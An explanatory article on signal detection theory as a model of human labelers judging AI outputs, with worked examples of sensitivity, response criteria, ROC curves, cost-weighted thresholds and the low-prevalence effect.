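# Signal detection theory as a model of human labelers spotting flaws in AI outputs

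## How does signal detection theory describe a person checking AI outputs?

Signal detection theory is a mathematical model of how people make yes-or-no decisions when the evidence is uncertain. Psychologists developed it in the 1950s and 1960s to study how people detect faint lights and sounds, and researchers have since used it to study memory, medical diagnosis and eyewitness identification. It separates how well a person can tell one state of the world from another from how much evidence the person wants before saying yes. A plain count of mistakes combines the two. For example, a person who lets many faulty AI outputs through may be unable to see the faults, or may notice something suspicious but decide that it is not enough to object to.

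AI companies pay or assign people, called labelers, to check model outputs. A labeler reads an output, such as an answer, a summary or a piece of code, and either passes or fails it, rates it on a scale, or compares it with another output for the same request and picks the better one. Developers use these judgments to test a model and decide whether to release it.

Developers also use labelers' answers in training. They usually start by training a second model, the reward model, to score outputs so that the scores predict which ones the labelers passed, rated highly or preferred. They then train the main model to produce outputs that score well. Because the reward model can score far more outputs than people could read, a labeler's habit of letting a certain kind of mistake through can influence training well beyond the items the labeler saw.

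### The four outcomes

In the simplest case, a labeler either flags an output as flawed or passes it. A flaw is any defect the labeler is supposed to find, such as a false statement, an invented source or a bug. Since the output either has a flaw or doesn't, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Labeler flags the output | Labeler passes the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Flawed output** | Hit | Miss |
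| **Sound output** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The names come from detection experiments, in which the observer reports whether a signal is present. Here the flaw is the signal, so flagging an output counts as a "yes". Some AI papers treat approval as the positive answer and call a miss a "false positive", which can confuse people who read both literatures.

People make both kinds of error when they check AI. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an overview for general readers, describes some overseers who struggle to tell accurate outputs from inaccurate ones and others who introduce errors into correct outputs.

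Two proportions summarize a labeler's record. The hit rate, H, is the share of flawed outputs that the labeler flags. The false-alarm rate, FA, is the share of sound outputs that the labeler flags. The miss rate is 1 − H and the correct-rejection rate is 1 − FA, so neither adds information.

Neither H nor FA means much alone. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) illustrates this with a memory test in which a participant studies 25 faces, sees the same 25 again, and answers "yes, I saw this one" every time. The score is perfect, but a participant who remembered nothing and always said yes would get the same score. Similarly, if a manager tests labelers only on flawed outputs, one who flags everything will look excellent.

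### Evidence and the criterion

Signal detection theory treats a labeler's impression of how wrong an output looks as a single number, called the evidence. Flawed outputs produce more evidence on average, but the amount varies from one output to the next. A correct claim can look suspicious because it is surprising, and an invented citation can look fine if it is perfectly formatted. The evidence also varies with the labeler's attention.

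The model assumes that the evidence from sound outputs follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, and that the evidence from flawed outputs follows another bell curve further to the right. The standard version also assumes that both curves have the same width, which may not hold for real labelers. Where the curves overlap, the evidence could have come from either kind of output.

The labeler still has to answer yes or no, so they need a cut-off, called the criterion. They flag every output whose evidence lies above it and pass the rest. Moving the criterion to the right produces fewer false alarms and more misses, and moving it to the left does the opposite. As long as the curves overlap, no position removes both kinds of error. OECS stresses that these errors are not guesses. When a labeler passes a flawed output, the output did look acceptable by that labeler's standard.

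Two quantities describe the whole arrangement:

- **Sensitivity, d'** (read "d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. If d' is 0, flawed and sound outputs look the same to the labeler. A larger d' means less overlap.
- **The criterion, c**, is the distance from the midpoint between the peaks to the labeler's cut-off, also in standard deviations. Positive c means that the labeler is reluctant to flag, and negative c means that the labeler is quick to flag. Psychologists call these positions "conservative" and "liberal".

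A labeler whose criterion is away from the midpoint has a response bias. This bias can be appropriate, because the best criterion depends on how common flaws are and how bad each kind of error is.

People checking language models seem to differ in where they draw this line. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes evaluators who kept disagreeing even after the researchers simplified the task, partly because the evaluators had different personal thresholds for "good enough". They were also often satisfied with long, well-structured answers, whose density could hide contradictions and factual errors.

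That second observation could reflect a change in either d' or c. If polish makes flawed answers look better but leaves sound ones as they were, the two curves move closer together and d' falls. If polish makes every answer look better by the same amount, both curves slide to the left while the labeler's own standard stays where it was. The measured c then goes up, because c is measured relative to the curves, so a high c does not prove that a labeler has decided to be lenient. The study did not separate the two quantities, and disagreement among evaluators would be compatible with a change in either.

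### Calculating d' and c

Nobody can observe the evidence inside a labeler's head, but the hit rate and the false-alarm rate are enough to locate the curves and the cut-off. The function z makes this possible by converting a proportion into a distance along a bell curve.

A standard deviation is the usual unit of spread. About 68% of a normal distribution lies within one standard deviation of its mean and about 95% within two. For any proportion p, z(p) is the point that has that proportion of the distribution below it, measured in standard deviations from the mean. Half the distribution lies below the mean, so z(0.50) = 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the mean, so z(0.84) is about +1, and by symmetry z(0.16) is about −1. Similarly, z(0.977) is about +2 and z(0.023) is about −2. In Excel, the function is NORM.S.INV.

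The formulas follow in a few lines. Put the zero of the evidence scale at the midpoint between the two peaks. The flawed outputs then have their peak at +d'/2, the sound outputs have theirs at −d'/2, and the cut-off is at c. The hit rate is the share of the flawed curve that lies above c. Since the peak of that curve is d'/2 − c above the cut-off,

z(H) = d'/2 − c.

The false-alarm rate is the share of the sound curve above the same cut-off, so

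z(FA) = −d'/2 − c.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives sensitivity, and adding them gives the criterion:

d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

The sign of c is worth checking when comparing studies. OECS describes a participant who says yes too readily as having c = −1, which agrees with the formula above, but its tables leave out the minus sign, so their values have the opposite sign.

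The formulas fail when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. This happens easily with short tests. A labeler who catches all 25 flaws in a test has H = 1, but would surely miss at least one in a longer test. One common correction counts half an error, which gives H = 24.5/25 = 0.98. Another adds one half to the number of hits and one to the number of flawed items, and does the same for false alarms and sound items, which gives nearly the same answer here. OECS recommends such corrections for the occasional extreme score and a better test when there are many, since a test on which most people get perfect scores is too easy to measure anything.

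### Three labelers

Suppose three labelers each check the same 1,000 outputs, of which 200 are flawed and 800 are sound.

| | Labeler A | Labeler B | Labeler C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, H | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| False-alarm rate, FA | 0.16 | 0.023 | 0.31 |
| Hits | 168 | 100 | 138 |
| Misses | 32 | 100 | 62 |
| False alarms | 128 | 18 | 248 |
| Correct rejections | 672 | 782 | 552 |
| Accuracy | 84% | 88% | 69% |
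| Sensitivity, d' | about 2 | about 2 | about 1 |
| Criterion, c | 0 | about +1 | 0 |

For labeler A, z(0.84) is about +1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Their difference is 2 and their sum is 0, so d' is 2 and the criterion is at the midpoint. For labeler B, z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.023) is about −2. The difference is again 2, but the criterion, which is half the sum with its sign reversed, is +1. B can tell flawed outputs from sound ones as well as A can, but needs one more standard deviation of evidence before flagging an output.

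Labeler B is more accurate than labeler A, at 88% to 84%, but misses 100 of the 200 flaws, while A misses 32. B can miss more flaws and still be more accurate because sound outputs outnumber flawed ones four to one. B catches 68 fewer flaws than A but raises about 110 fewer false alarms, and accuracy weights both kinds of error equally.

The ranking depends on the share of outputs that are flawed. A is 84% accurate on both sound and flawed outputs, while B is 97.7% accurate on sound outputs and 50% on flawed ones. B is more accurate overall when fewer than about 29% of the outputs are flawed. If half were flawed, B's accuracy would drop to 74% and A's would stay at 84%, even though neither labeler had changed. A person who passed all 1,000 outputs without reading them would be 80% accurate, well above labeler C, who does read them.

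B's flags are right about 85% of the time. A's are right only about 57% of the time, because 128 of the 296 outputs that A flags are sound. A developer who wants a short, reliable list of flaws might therefore prefer B. One who plans to use the passed outputs as examples of good work might prefer A, since 32 of the 704 outputs that A passed are flawed, compared with 100 of the 882 that B passed.

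For C, z(0.69) is about +0.5 and z(0.31) is about −0.5, so d' is only 1, with the criterion at the midpoint as it is for A. C misses more flaws than A and also raises more false alarms. Only lower sensitivity can explain both, because shifting A's criterion would reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. C still catches 138 flaws to B's 100, so a manager who counted only the flaws found would rank C above B, even though C is worse at telling flawed outputs from sound ones.

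B and C need different remedies. B needs a reason to flag on less evidence, rather than training in recognizing flaws, because B already separates the two kinds of output as well as A does. C needs more evidence, which might come from more time, the source documents or knowledge of the subject. Telling C to flag more readily would catch some of the 62 missed flaws but add to the 248 false alarms.

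*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI models that check other models' work, reports d' and c for the same reason. A checker's accuracy can change because it has become better at telling flawed work from sound work, or because it has become more likely to call any work flawed.

### The ROC curve

If a labeler's sensitivity stays fixed while the criterion moves, the hit rate and false-alarm rate move together along a curve. Plotted with false alarms on the horizontal axis and hits on the vertical, this is the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. Rearranging the formula for d' gives its equation,

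z(H) = z(FA) + d',

so each level of sensitivity has its own curve. The values below come from that equation.

| Criterion, c | H at d' = 2 | FA at d' = 2 | H at d' = 1 | FA at d' = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| −0.5 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| +0.5 | 0.69 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| +1 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.07 |

Labelers A and B lie on the d' = 2 curve, and C lies on the d' = 1 curve. The table shows the effect of C's lower sensitivity. To catch 84% of the flaws, as A does, C would have to move the criterion to −0.5, which gives a false-alarm rate of 0.50. Among 800 sound outputs, C would then raise 400 false alarms, compared with A's 128.

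A labeler with no sensitivity, who flags flawed and sound outputs at the same rate, lies on the diagonal from the bottom left corner of the plot to the top right. Better labelers' curves bow further towards the top left, where hits are frequent and false alarms rare. The area under the curve measures this, from 0.5 for the diagonal to 1 for perfect separation. It is about 0.76 for d' = 1 and 0.92 for d' = 2. Many applied researchers prefer the area to d' because it does not depend on the two bell curves having equal width.

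The curve also describes labelers who rate outputs on a scale instead of passing or failing them. A labeler who uses six steps from "definitely sound" to "definitely flawed" sets five criteria, or cut-offs, along the evidence, and each has its own hit rate and false-alarm rate. One session of ratings can therefore give five points on the curve, while a session of pass-or-fail answers gives only one.

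A labeler choosing between two outputs doesn't need a criterion of this kind. If one output is flawed and the other sound, the labeler can simply reject whichever looks worse. The chance of choosing correctly then equals the area under the ROC curve, about 92% for A and B and 76% for C. OECS recommends such forced choices to researchers who want to measure discrimination without worrying about bias. However, a forced choice shows only which output the labeler found better, not whether both were flawed. Anyone who needs to know whether an output is fit to release has to ask for a yes or a no, and the labeler then needs a criterion again.

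### Where the model came from

The central idea of signal detection theory, that a sensation is a noisy measurement, dates to 1860, when the German psychologist Gustav Fechner proposed it. A person who compares a weight of 20 grams with one of 18 will sometimes feel the lighter one as heavier, and the frequency of that mistake shows how far apart the two sensations are. Fechner took the bell curve from Carl Friedrich Gauss, who had used it to describe errors in physical measurement. In 1927 Louis Thurstone extended the method to things with no physical scale, such as people's preference for one brand over another.

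These were comparisons and did not require a criterion. In 1954 Wilson Tanner and John Swets applied the approach to tasks in which an observer sees one item at a time and answers yes or no. David Green and Swets later wrote the classic book on the theory, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966). Radar was a standard example, and Stafford still uses it in *good bias* to introduce the four outcomes, with an airborne threat as the signal. Diagnostic medicine adopted ROC analysis in the 1970s and 1980s. A doctor checking scans for signs of disease has much the same task as a labeler checking outputs for flaws.

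### From radar operators to overseers of AI

Labelers are one group among the many people who now oversee AI systems. Others include radiologists who review a diagnostic tool's findings and recruiters who review its shortlists. European law requires some of this work: Article 14 of the EU's AI Act calls for effective human oversight of high-risk systems. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, used signal detection theory to ask what "effective" would take. (The article came out in November 2024 and belongs to the March 2025 issue of the journal *Minds and Machines*.)

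They argue that oversight can reduce risk only if overseers reliably detect errors, which include both inaccurate and unfair outputs. They define sensitivity as how well people can detect errors, and response bias as the tendency to report an error given the evidence a person perceives. They divide the influences on sensitivity and response bias into factors related to the task, the system and the person. The framework is conceptual, and is more a way to sort hypotheses about oversight than a set of measured effects.

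Separating d' from c is useful because two changes to a labeler's job can increase misses by the same amount for different reasons. For example, a labeler might have to judge whether a summary is faithful to a long report. If the employer removes access to the report, misses will rise because poorer evidence lowers d'. If the employer starts complaining about every false alarm, misses will rise because c shifts. These examples are hypothetical, and telling the two causes apart in a real workplace would require data on both hits and false alarms.

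Langer and colleagues find the theory straightforward to apply to inaccuracy and harder to apply to unfairness. The four outcomes require a fact about which outputs are flawed, as there is with an arithmetic error. Somebody has to choose a standard of fairness before an output can be classed as unfair, and Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) note in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that the competing definitions of fairness cannot all be satisfied at once.

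A hiring tool might recommend equal shares of men and women but make more mistakes about the women. An overseer who looks for equal shares will pass it, while a colleague who looks for equal error rates will flag it. Each will appear to have poor sensitivity when scored by the other's standard, though both may be applying their own definition correctly. Labelers who judge whether an answer is helpful or appropriate in tone face the same difficulty, so a low d' on such tasks may reflect an unclear definition of the flaw.

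In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) use signal detection theory in a broader framework for human oversight, which they developed from discussions at a 2025 research seminar. They divide oversight into monitoring a system and intervening when something is wrong, and they describe monitoring as a signal detection task. The overseer notices cues, interprets them and accumulates evidence until there is enough to justify intervening, and this threshold is the criterion in signal detection theory.

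They name three preconditions for successful monitoring. Overseers need the relevant information, such as a valid confidence estimate or an external benchmark to check an output against. They have to be able to notice it, and a badly designed screen, too little time or poor training can prevent that. They also have to interpret it correctly, which depends on their experience, their prior beliefs and the downsides they expect from errors and interventions.

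Signal detection theory suggests how to assign these preconditions to d' or c, which the framework itself does not do. Missing information and unnoticed cues bring the two curves closer together, so they lower sensitivity. Beliefs about how often the system fails, and about how serious a mistake would be, affect how much evidence seems enough, so they move the criterion. Experience could plausibly affect both. Gaube and colleagues also warn about productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. Such targets could raise the criterion, and could also lower sensitivity by cutting the time spent on each output.

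The theory suits labelers better than it suits many of the overseers in the framework, for two reasons. A person watching a running system has to decide when to act as well as whether to act, while a labeler usually receives separate items and must answer each one, much like a participant in a detection experiment. An overseer may also detect a problem without having the authority or means to stop it, which is why Gaube and colleagues set separate preconditions for intervention. Labelers don't have this limitation, because flagging the output is itself the intervention.

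The theory also affects how one would test a checker. Langer and colleagues contrast two ways of establishing that oversight works. An auditor can go through a checklist, confirming for example that overseers have received training and have a stop button. Or researchers can observe whether overseers actually detect erroneous outputs, which takes far more resources but measures detection directly. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* takes the experimental approach, using signal detection theory to analyze error detection in two online experiments. Participants validated information that an AI system had extracted. One experiment varied what they learned before the task, and the other varied how the information appeared during it.

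*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for job candidates who work with an AI assistant. In its checking tasks, a candidate receives a draft that mixes unsupported statements with true ones. Correcting an unsupported statement is a hit, and changing a true one is a false alarm. A candidate could score many hits by distrusting everything, so the test places true but surprising statements beside the errors, and candidates must leave these unchanged. Peh and colleagues work for the institute that is developing the test as a commercial product, and their evidence for it so far comes from simulated candidates.

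## How readily should a labeler flag an output?

Labelers A and B in the previous section have equal sensitivity and differ only in how much evidence they require before flagging an output. To decide whose criterion is better, a developer needs to know how common flaws are and what each of the four outcomes is worth. The best criterion is the one with the highest expected value, which is the average value over many outputs.

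### Deriving the best criterion

In *Signal Detection Theory*, Landy derives the rule for any observer who answers yes or no. For a labeler, let V_H be the value of a hit and V_CR the value of a correct rejection. Let C_M and C_FA be the costs of a miss and a false alarm, written as positive numbers.

Suppose that after reading an output the labeler puts the probability of a flaw at p. Flagging produces a hit with probability p and a false alarm with probability 1 − p, so on average it is worth

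p × V_H − (1 − p) × C_FA.

Passing produces a correct rejection with probability 1 − p and a miss with probability p, so it is worth

(1 − p) × V_CR − p × C_M.

The labeler should flag when the first amount is larger. Collecting the terms in p on one side gives

p / (1 − p) > (V_CR + C_FA) / (V_H + C_M).

The left side is the odds that the output is flawed. On the right, the numerator is how much better it is to pass a sound output than to flag it, and the denominator is how much better it is to flag a flawed output than to pass it. If correct answers have no value beyond avoiding an error, the right side is the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. When the two errors are equally harmful, the labeler should flag any output that is more likely flawed than sound. When a miss is ten times as harmful, the labeler should flag once p, the probability of a flaw, passes 1/11, or about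 9%.

The probability p depends on how common flaws are and on how bad this output looks. Bayes' rule combines the two: the odds after reading equal the odds before reading multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is the height of the flawed curve divided by the height of the sound curve at the evidence the labeler has. It is 1 at the midpoint, where both kinds of output produce that much evidence equally often, and it grows to the right. Dividing both sides by the odds before reading turns the rule into "flag when the likelihood ratio exceeds β", where

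β = [P(sound) / P(flawed)] × [(V_CR + C_FA) / (V_H + C_M)].

The last step converts β into a position on the evidence scale. With the peaks at +d'/2 and −d'/2 as before, dividing the flawed curve by the sound one cancels the squared terms, which leaves a likelihood ratio of e^(d'x) at point x. This equals β when x = ln β / d', so the best criterion is

c = ln β / d'.

*Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* (Locke and Robinson, 2021) gives the formula for c in this form. Landy measures the criterion from the peak of the curve for sound outputs, so his version has an extra d'/2. The likelihood-ratio rule also holds for curves of other shapes, but the formula for c applies only to two bell curves of equal width.

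Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, the rarity of flaws and the seriousness of each kind of error add separate terms to c. Often one term raises c while the other lowers it. Landy's examples are airport baggage screeners and radiologists. They look for something rare, which calls for a high criterion, but a miss can be disastrous, which calls for a low one.

### A task in which 5% of outputs are flawed

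A labeler with d' = 1 checks 10,000 outputs, of which 500 (5%) are flawed. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the best criterion is the one that maximizes accuracy. β is then 0.95/0.05 = 19, and c is ln 19, or about 2.94. With that criterion, the labeler would flag only 0.7% of the flawed outputs, catching about four flaws and raising about three false alarms. The labeler would judge about one more output correctly than if they had passed all 10,000 unread.

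Now suppose a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. β falls to 1.9 and c to about 0.64, which is the earlier 2.94 minus ln 10. The labeler catches 44% of flaws and flags 13% of sound outputs. In 1,000 outputs, that is 22 of the 50 flaws and about 120 false alarms, so only about 15.5% of the flags are right. Every flagged output still had at least a 9% chance of being flawed, which is enough to justify a flag at that ratio. A manager who looked only at the flags might mistake this policy for carelessness.

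This change lowers accuracy from 95% to 85% but reduces the total penalty for errors by about a fifth. Lynn and Barrett (2014), in *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory*, show the same conflict in a simulation where half the items were targets. Correct answers earned 10 points, a false alarm lost 15 and a miss lost 1. A neutral criterion gave the highest accuracy, 84%, and earned 7.1 points per decision. A criterion of 0.4 earned 7.5 points per decision but lowered accuracy to 82%.

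The table adds a labeler with d' = 2 who does the same job.

| Sensitivity | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Flags that are right | Approved outputs that are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d' = 1 | 1 | 2.94 | 0.7% | 0.03% | 57% | 5.0% |
| d' = 1 | 10 | 0.64 | 44% | 13% | 15.5% | 3.2% |
| d' = 2 | 1 | 1.47 | 32% | 0.7% | 71% | 3.5% |
| d' = 2 | 10 | 0.32 | 75% | 9% | 30% | 1.4% |

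Doubling d' halves c but doesn't change β. A labeler with better evidence can rely more on it and less on the base rate and the costs. Lynn and Barrett compare this to crossing a cluttered room, where people walk more cautiously in the dark even though the obstacles are no more numerous or painful. A labeler with no sensitivity should ignore the evidence and pass every output if β is above 1, or flag every output if β is below 1.

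This complicates comparisons between labelers. An extreme c may be a sensible response to poor evidence, so a manager who sees a low d' and an extreme c in one labeler might be wrong to diagnose two faults. A second labeler with an equally low d' and a more moderate c could be the one who has failed to adjust their criterion.

The table also shows the gains from a better criterion and from better evidence. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, moving the d' = 1 labeler from the most accurate criterion to the best one reduces the harm of errors per 1,000 outputs from the equivalent of 497 false alarms to 399. Raising d' to 2 then reduces it to 213. Swets, Dawes and Monahan, in *Better Decisions through Science*, likewise treat raising accuracy and making decisions more useful as two separate methods, and a developer can use both.

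β should be calculated from the prevalence of flaws among outputs like the one being judged. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, apply this to people who work with an automatic alarm. Suppose an automatic checker catches 84% of flaws, flags 16% of sound outputs, and makes its errors independently of the labeler's. The chance of a flaw rises from 5% to about 22% after an alarm and falls to about 1% without one. For the labeler with d' = 1 and costly misses, the best c is about −1.0 after an alarm and +2.3 without one.

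### What gets through

For a developer who releases the approved outputs or trains on them, the share of those outputs that are flawed may matter more than the hit rate. It is

P(flawed) × (1 − H) / [P(flawed) × (1 − H) + P(sound) × (1 − FA)].

When 20% of outputs are flawed, about 4.5% of the outputs that A approves are flawed, compared with about 11% for B. B misses 68 more flawed outputs than A but raises about 110 fewer false alarms, so the developer should prefer A if a miss is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a false alarm.

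A low share of flaws among approved outputs doesn't prove that the checking was good. If only 5% of the outputs were flawed before checking, the shares would be about 1% for A and 2.6% for B, even though neither labeler had changed. In the table above, the most accurate labeler with d' = 1 approves a set that is 5.0% flawed, almost the same share as before checking.

### Best for whom?

The formula can also be used in reverse, to infer how bad a miss would have to be, relative to a false alarm, to justify an existing threshold. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) show how in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*. At 20% prevalence, A's neutral criterion is best if a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, and B's is best if a false alarm is about 1.8 times as bad as a miss. Kaivanto and Steel caution that such implied values need not be anyone's actual motive, so B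 may just have a habit of giving outputs the benefit of the doubt.

B may also have read the pay scheme correctly. A company might review every flag and fine the labeler for each false alarm, but recheck only one in ten approved outputs, with the same fine for each miss it finds. A miss then costs the labeler, on average, a tenth as much as a false alarm. At 5% prevalence and d' = 1, the labeler's β is 190 and the best c is about 5.2, which means almost never flagging. If a miss is ten times as bad for the developer as a false alarm, the developer's best c for the same labeler is 0.64. Requiring a written explanation for every flag would widen the gap, since the extra work makes hits less rewarding and false alarms worse for the labeler. In practice, people tend to move their criterion less than the formula implies they should, as the section on pay and instructions describes.

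So a labeler can have a response bias and still be using the best criterion, given the losses that errors cause. Calling the labeler *too* reluctant requires specifying whose losses count and how large they are. Peh and colleagues likewise define over-reliance on AI as a criterion too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one too strict. The terms "conservatism" and "conservative" are easy to confuse here. Locke and Robinson use "conservatism" for a criterion that lies between neutral and the best one, whereas a "conservative" labeler is reluctant to flag. A labeler can show conservatism by flagging too little when flaws are common and misses are serious, or by flagging too much when flaws are rare.

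### When the costs are unknown or disputed

The statistics don't determine how much weight to give each kind of error. Kaivanto and Steel treat this as a value judgment that somebody has to make separately, and they give two examples from medicine. A 1971 analysis based on physicians' attitudes put the stakes of a missed tuberculosis case at 400 times those of a false alarm. Even with that ratio, a test with d' = 1 and the American prevalence of 5 cases in 10,000 give a β of 5, and the best threshold catches only 14% of cases. In Lusaka province in Zambia, where the prevalence in 2009 was 87 in 10,000, the same ratio gives a β of 0.28, and the best threshold catches 96% of cases but also flags 78% of healthy people.

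Their second example, lead poisoning, shows why the formula uses differences between outcomes. A missed case cost $6,159, but a correctly diagnosed one still cost $4,361, so the diagnosis saved only $1,798. Likewise, a developer who rarely acts on flagged outputs gains little from a hit, however harmful the flaws are.

Few organizations have figures like these. Herzog (2016), in *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions*, observes that decision makers in health care are often unaware of the ratio they apply, or unable or reluctant to state it. Herzog adds that it is often unclear whether their trade-off matches the values of the people affected. The same difficulty seems likely with AI outputs, where the developer pays for reviewing false alarms and users suffer many of the consequences of misses.

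Disagreement about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm can greatly change how often a labeler should flag. In the 5% example with d' = 1, someone who thinks a miss is five times as bad should want the labeler to catch 20% of flaws. Someone who thinks it is twenty times as bad should want the labeler to catch 71%, and accept false alarms on a third of sound outputs. With d' = 2, the catch rates are closer, at 63% and 85%, so the disagreement matters less when the labeler has better evidence.

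People can sometimes agree on a decision without agreeing on exactly how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Chen and colleagues calculated a break-even point for AI overseers that saw either no account or a detailed account of the steps behind a recommendation. With the detailed account, misses fell from 1.4% to zero and false alarms rose from 39% to 60%. For 500 flawed and 500 sound items, that is 7 fewer misses and 105 more false alarms, so the detailed account is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about fifteen times as bad as a false alarm. Someone who thinks a miss is three times as bad and someone who thinks it is eight times as bad can therefore agree to reject the change.

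Another option is to limit the false-alarm rate and catch as many flaws as possible within that limit, as the detection model in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) does. Without a limit or a penalty for false alarms, the best policy would be to reject everything. A limit suits a developer whose main constraint is reviewers' time, but it still implies how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. At d' = 1, a 5% limit is best if a miss is about six times as bad as a false alarm when 5% of outputs are flawed, but only about 1.3 times as bad when 20% are. A developer who keeps the same limit while prevalence changes is therefore changing the relative weight given to a miss, perhaps without noticing.

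Biegler and Brandtzæg point out in *Time-variant payoffs and signal detection theory* that the standard calculation of the best bias assumes stable payoffs, and that the best bias may even have the opposite sign when payoffs vary from trial to trial.

A labeler could also report how likely an output is to be flawed and leave the developer to decide whether to flag it. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey similarly argued in 1956 that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses and leave others to accept or reject them. The developer would flag outputs above a cut-off, which would be 50% if a miss is as bad as a false alarm and 9% if a miss is ten times as bad. The developer could change the cut-off later without having anyone read the outputs again. This works only if the labelers' probabilities are accurate, so that about 9% of the outputs given a 9% chance of a flaw are flawed.

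## Do labelers miss more flaws when flaws are rare?

The best criterion rises as flaws become rarer, so a labeler who only wants to be accurate should miss a larger share of them. Researchers have tested whether people behave this way mostly through visual search tasks, in which a person looks for a target among other objects, such as a weapon in an x-ray of a suitcase. In most of these experiments, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

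### Rare targets in baggage and mammograms

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images that imitated baggage x-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

An increase like this can be the right response to rare flaws. If only 1% of outputs were flawed and both errors were equally bad, labeler A's best criterion would be about 2.3, and A would miss about 90% of the flaws instead of 16%. In baggage screening and medicine, however, misses do far more harm than false alarms.

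Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the effect in a working hospital. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a screening service, slowly enough that cancer stayed almost as rare as usual. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a session where half the cases had cancer. According to a news summary, *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the later session. Prevalence was probably not the only difference between the two readings, since no patient's treatment depended on the second.

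In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, one of the researchers estimated that rarity might explain about half of the cancers that screening misses. The article also argues that people have little voluntary control over the effect, so reminding themselves that the target is important doesn't remove it. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, the effect also occurs in airport screeners and in drivers watching for hazards. But in a medical-image task described in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, even novices did not miss more of the rarer abnormalities, perhaps because the task was easy.

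The rarity of each kind of target matters, as well as the rarity of targets overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which 30 of the 78 forbidden items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found these items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. A labeler could similarly be good at finding common factual slips and still miss the one answer in a thousand that gives a dangerous drug dose.

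### Two thresholds

Wolfe and Van Wert explained the effect in 2010 with two thresholds. The identification threshold is the amount of evidence a person needs before calling an object a target, so it corresponds to the criterion. The quitting threshold determines how long a person searches before deciding there is no target. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence and give up sooner.

Eye tracking supports the idea that people give up sooner. Searchers look directly at fewer objects as prevalence falls, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* attributes most misses to incomplete searches, in which the person answers "absent" without inspecting the target.

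A labeler who stops reading early can appear to have a stricter criterion. Suppose labeler A starts reading only the first half of each output, and that flaws and false alarms are equally likely to come from either half. A would then flag about 45% of flawed outputs instead of 84%, and about 8% of sound ones instead of 16%. The formulas give a d' of about 1.3 and a c of about 0.75. c rises because A passes everything in the unread half, even though A still judges each sentence they read by the same standard. Asking A to be more suspicious would do little to catch flaws in the unread half.

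### The 2026 meta-analysis

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. Each contrasted a low prevalence (1% to 30%, mostly 2% to 5%) with a medium one (40% to 60%). The tasks ranged from finding a letter T among Ls to reading medical images.

They measured each difference as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation of the scores. They subtracted the low-prevalence score from the medium-prevalence score, so a negative g for the criterion means people were more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare.

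| Measure | Average g | 95% confidence interval | Range expected in a new study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion, c | −1.80 | −2.14 to −1.46 | −3.50 to −0.10 |
| Sensitivity, d' | 0.13 | −0.11 to 0.37 | −0.66 to 0.92 |

The criterion shift of g = 1.80 is very large by the standards of psychology, though c itself didn't necessarily rise by 1.80, since g and c use different units. The average change in sensitivity was small and could easily be zero. So when targets become rare, people on average seem to stay about as good at telling targets from other objects, but become less willing to report one.

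Caruso and colleagues then tested which features of a study went with a larger criterion shift. Studies that told participants after every trial whether they had been right had larger shifts than studies without feedback, by 0.97 in g. The shift also grew by about 0.05 for each percentage point of difference in prevalence. They detected no difference between novices and professionals, between types of image, or between time limits. Novices and professionals may still be affected differently, but this result gives no reason to expect expertise to protect a labeler.

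The feedback result is less secure than the main one. Caruso and colleagues ran 24 tests of this kind, and about one would be significant by chance even if none of the features mattered. The evidence for feedback was also modest (p = 0.034). But they had predicted the result, and experiments that vary feedback directly mostly agree with it. Caruso and colleagues found no effect of feedback given only at the end of a block of trials, but all six estimates of that effect came from a single publication.

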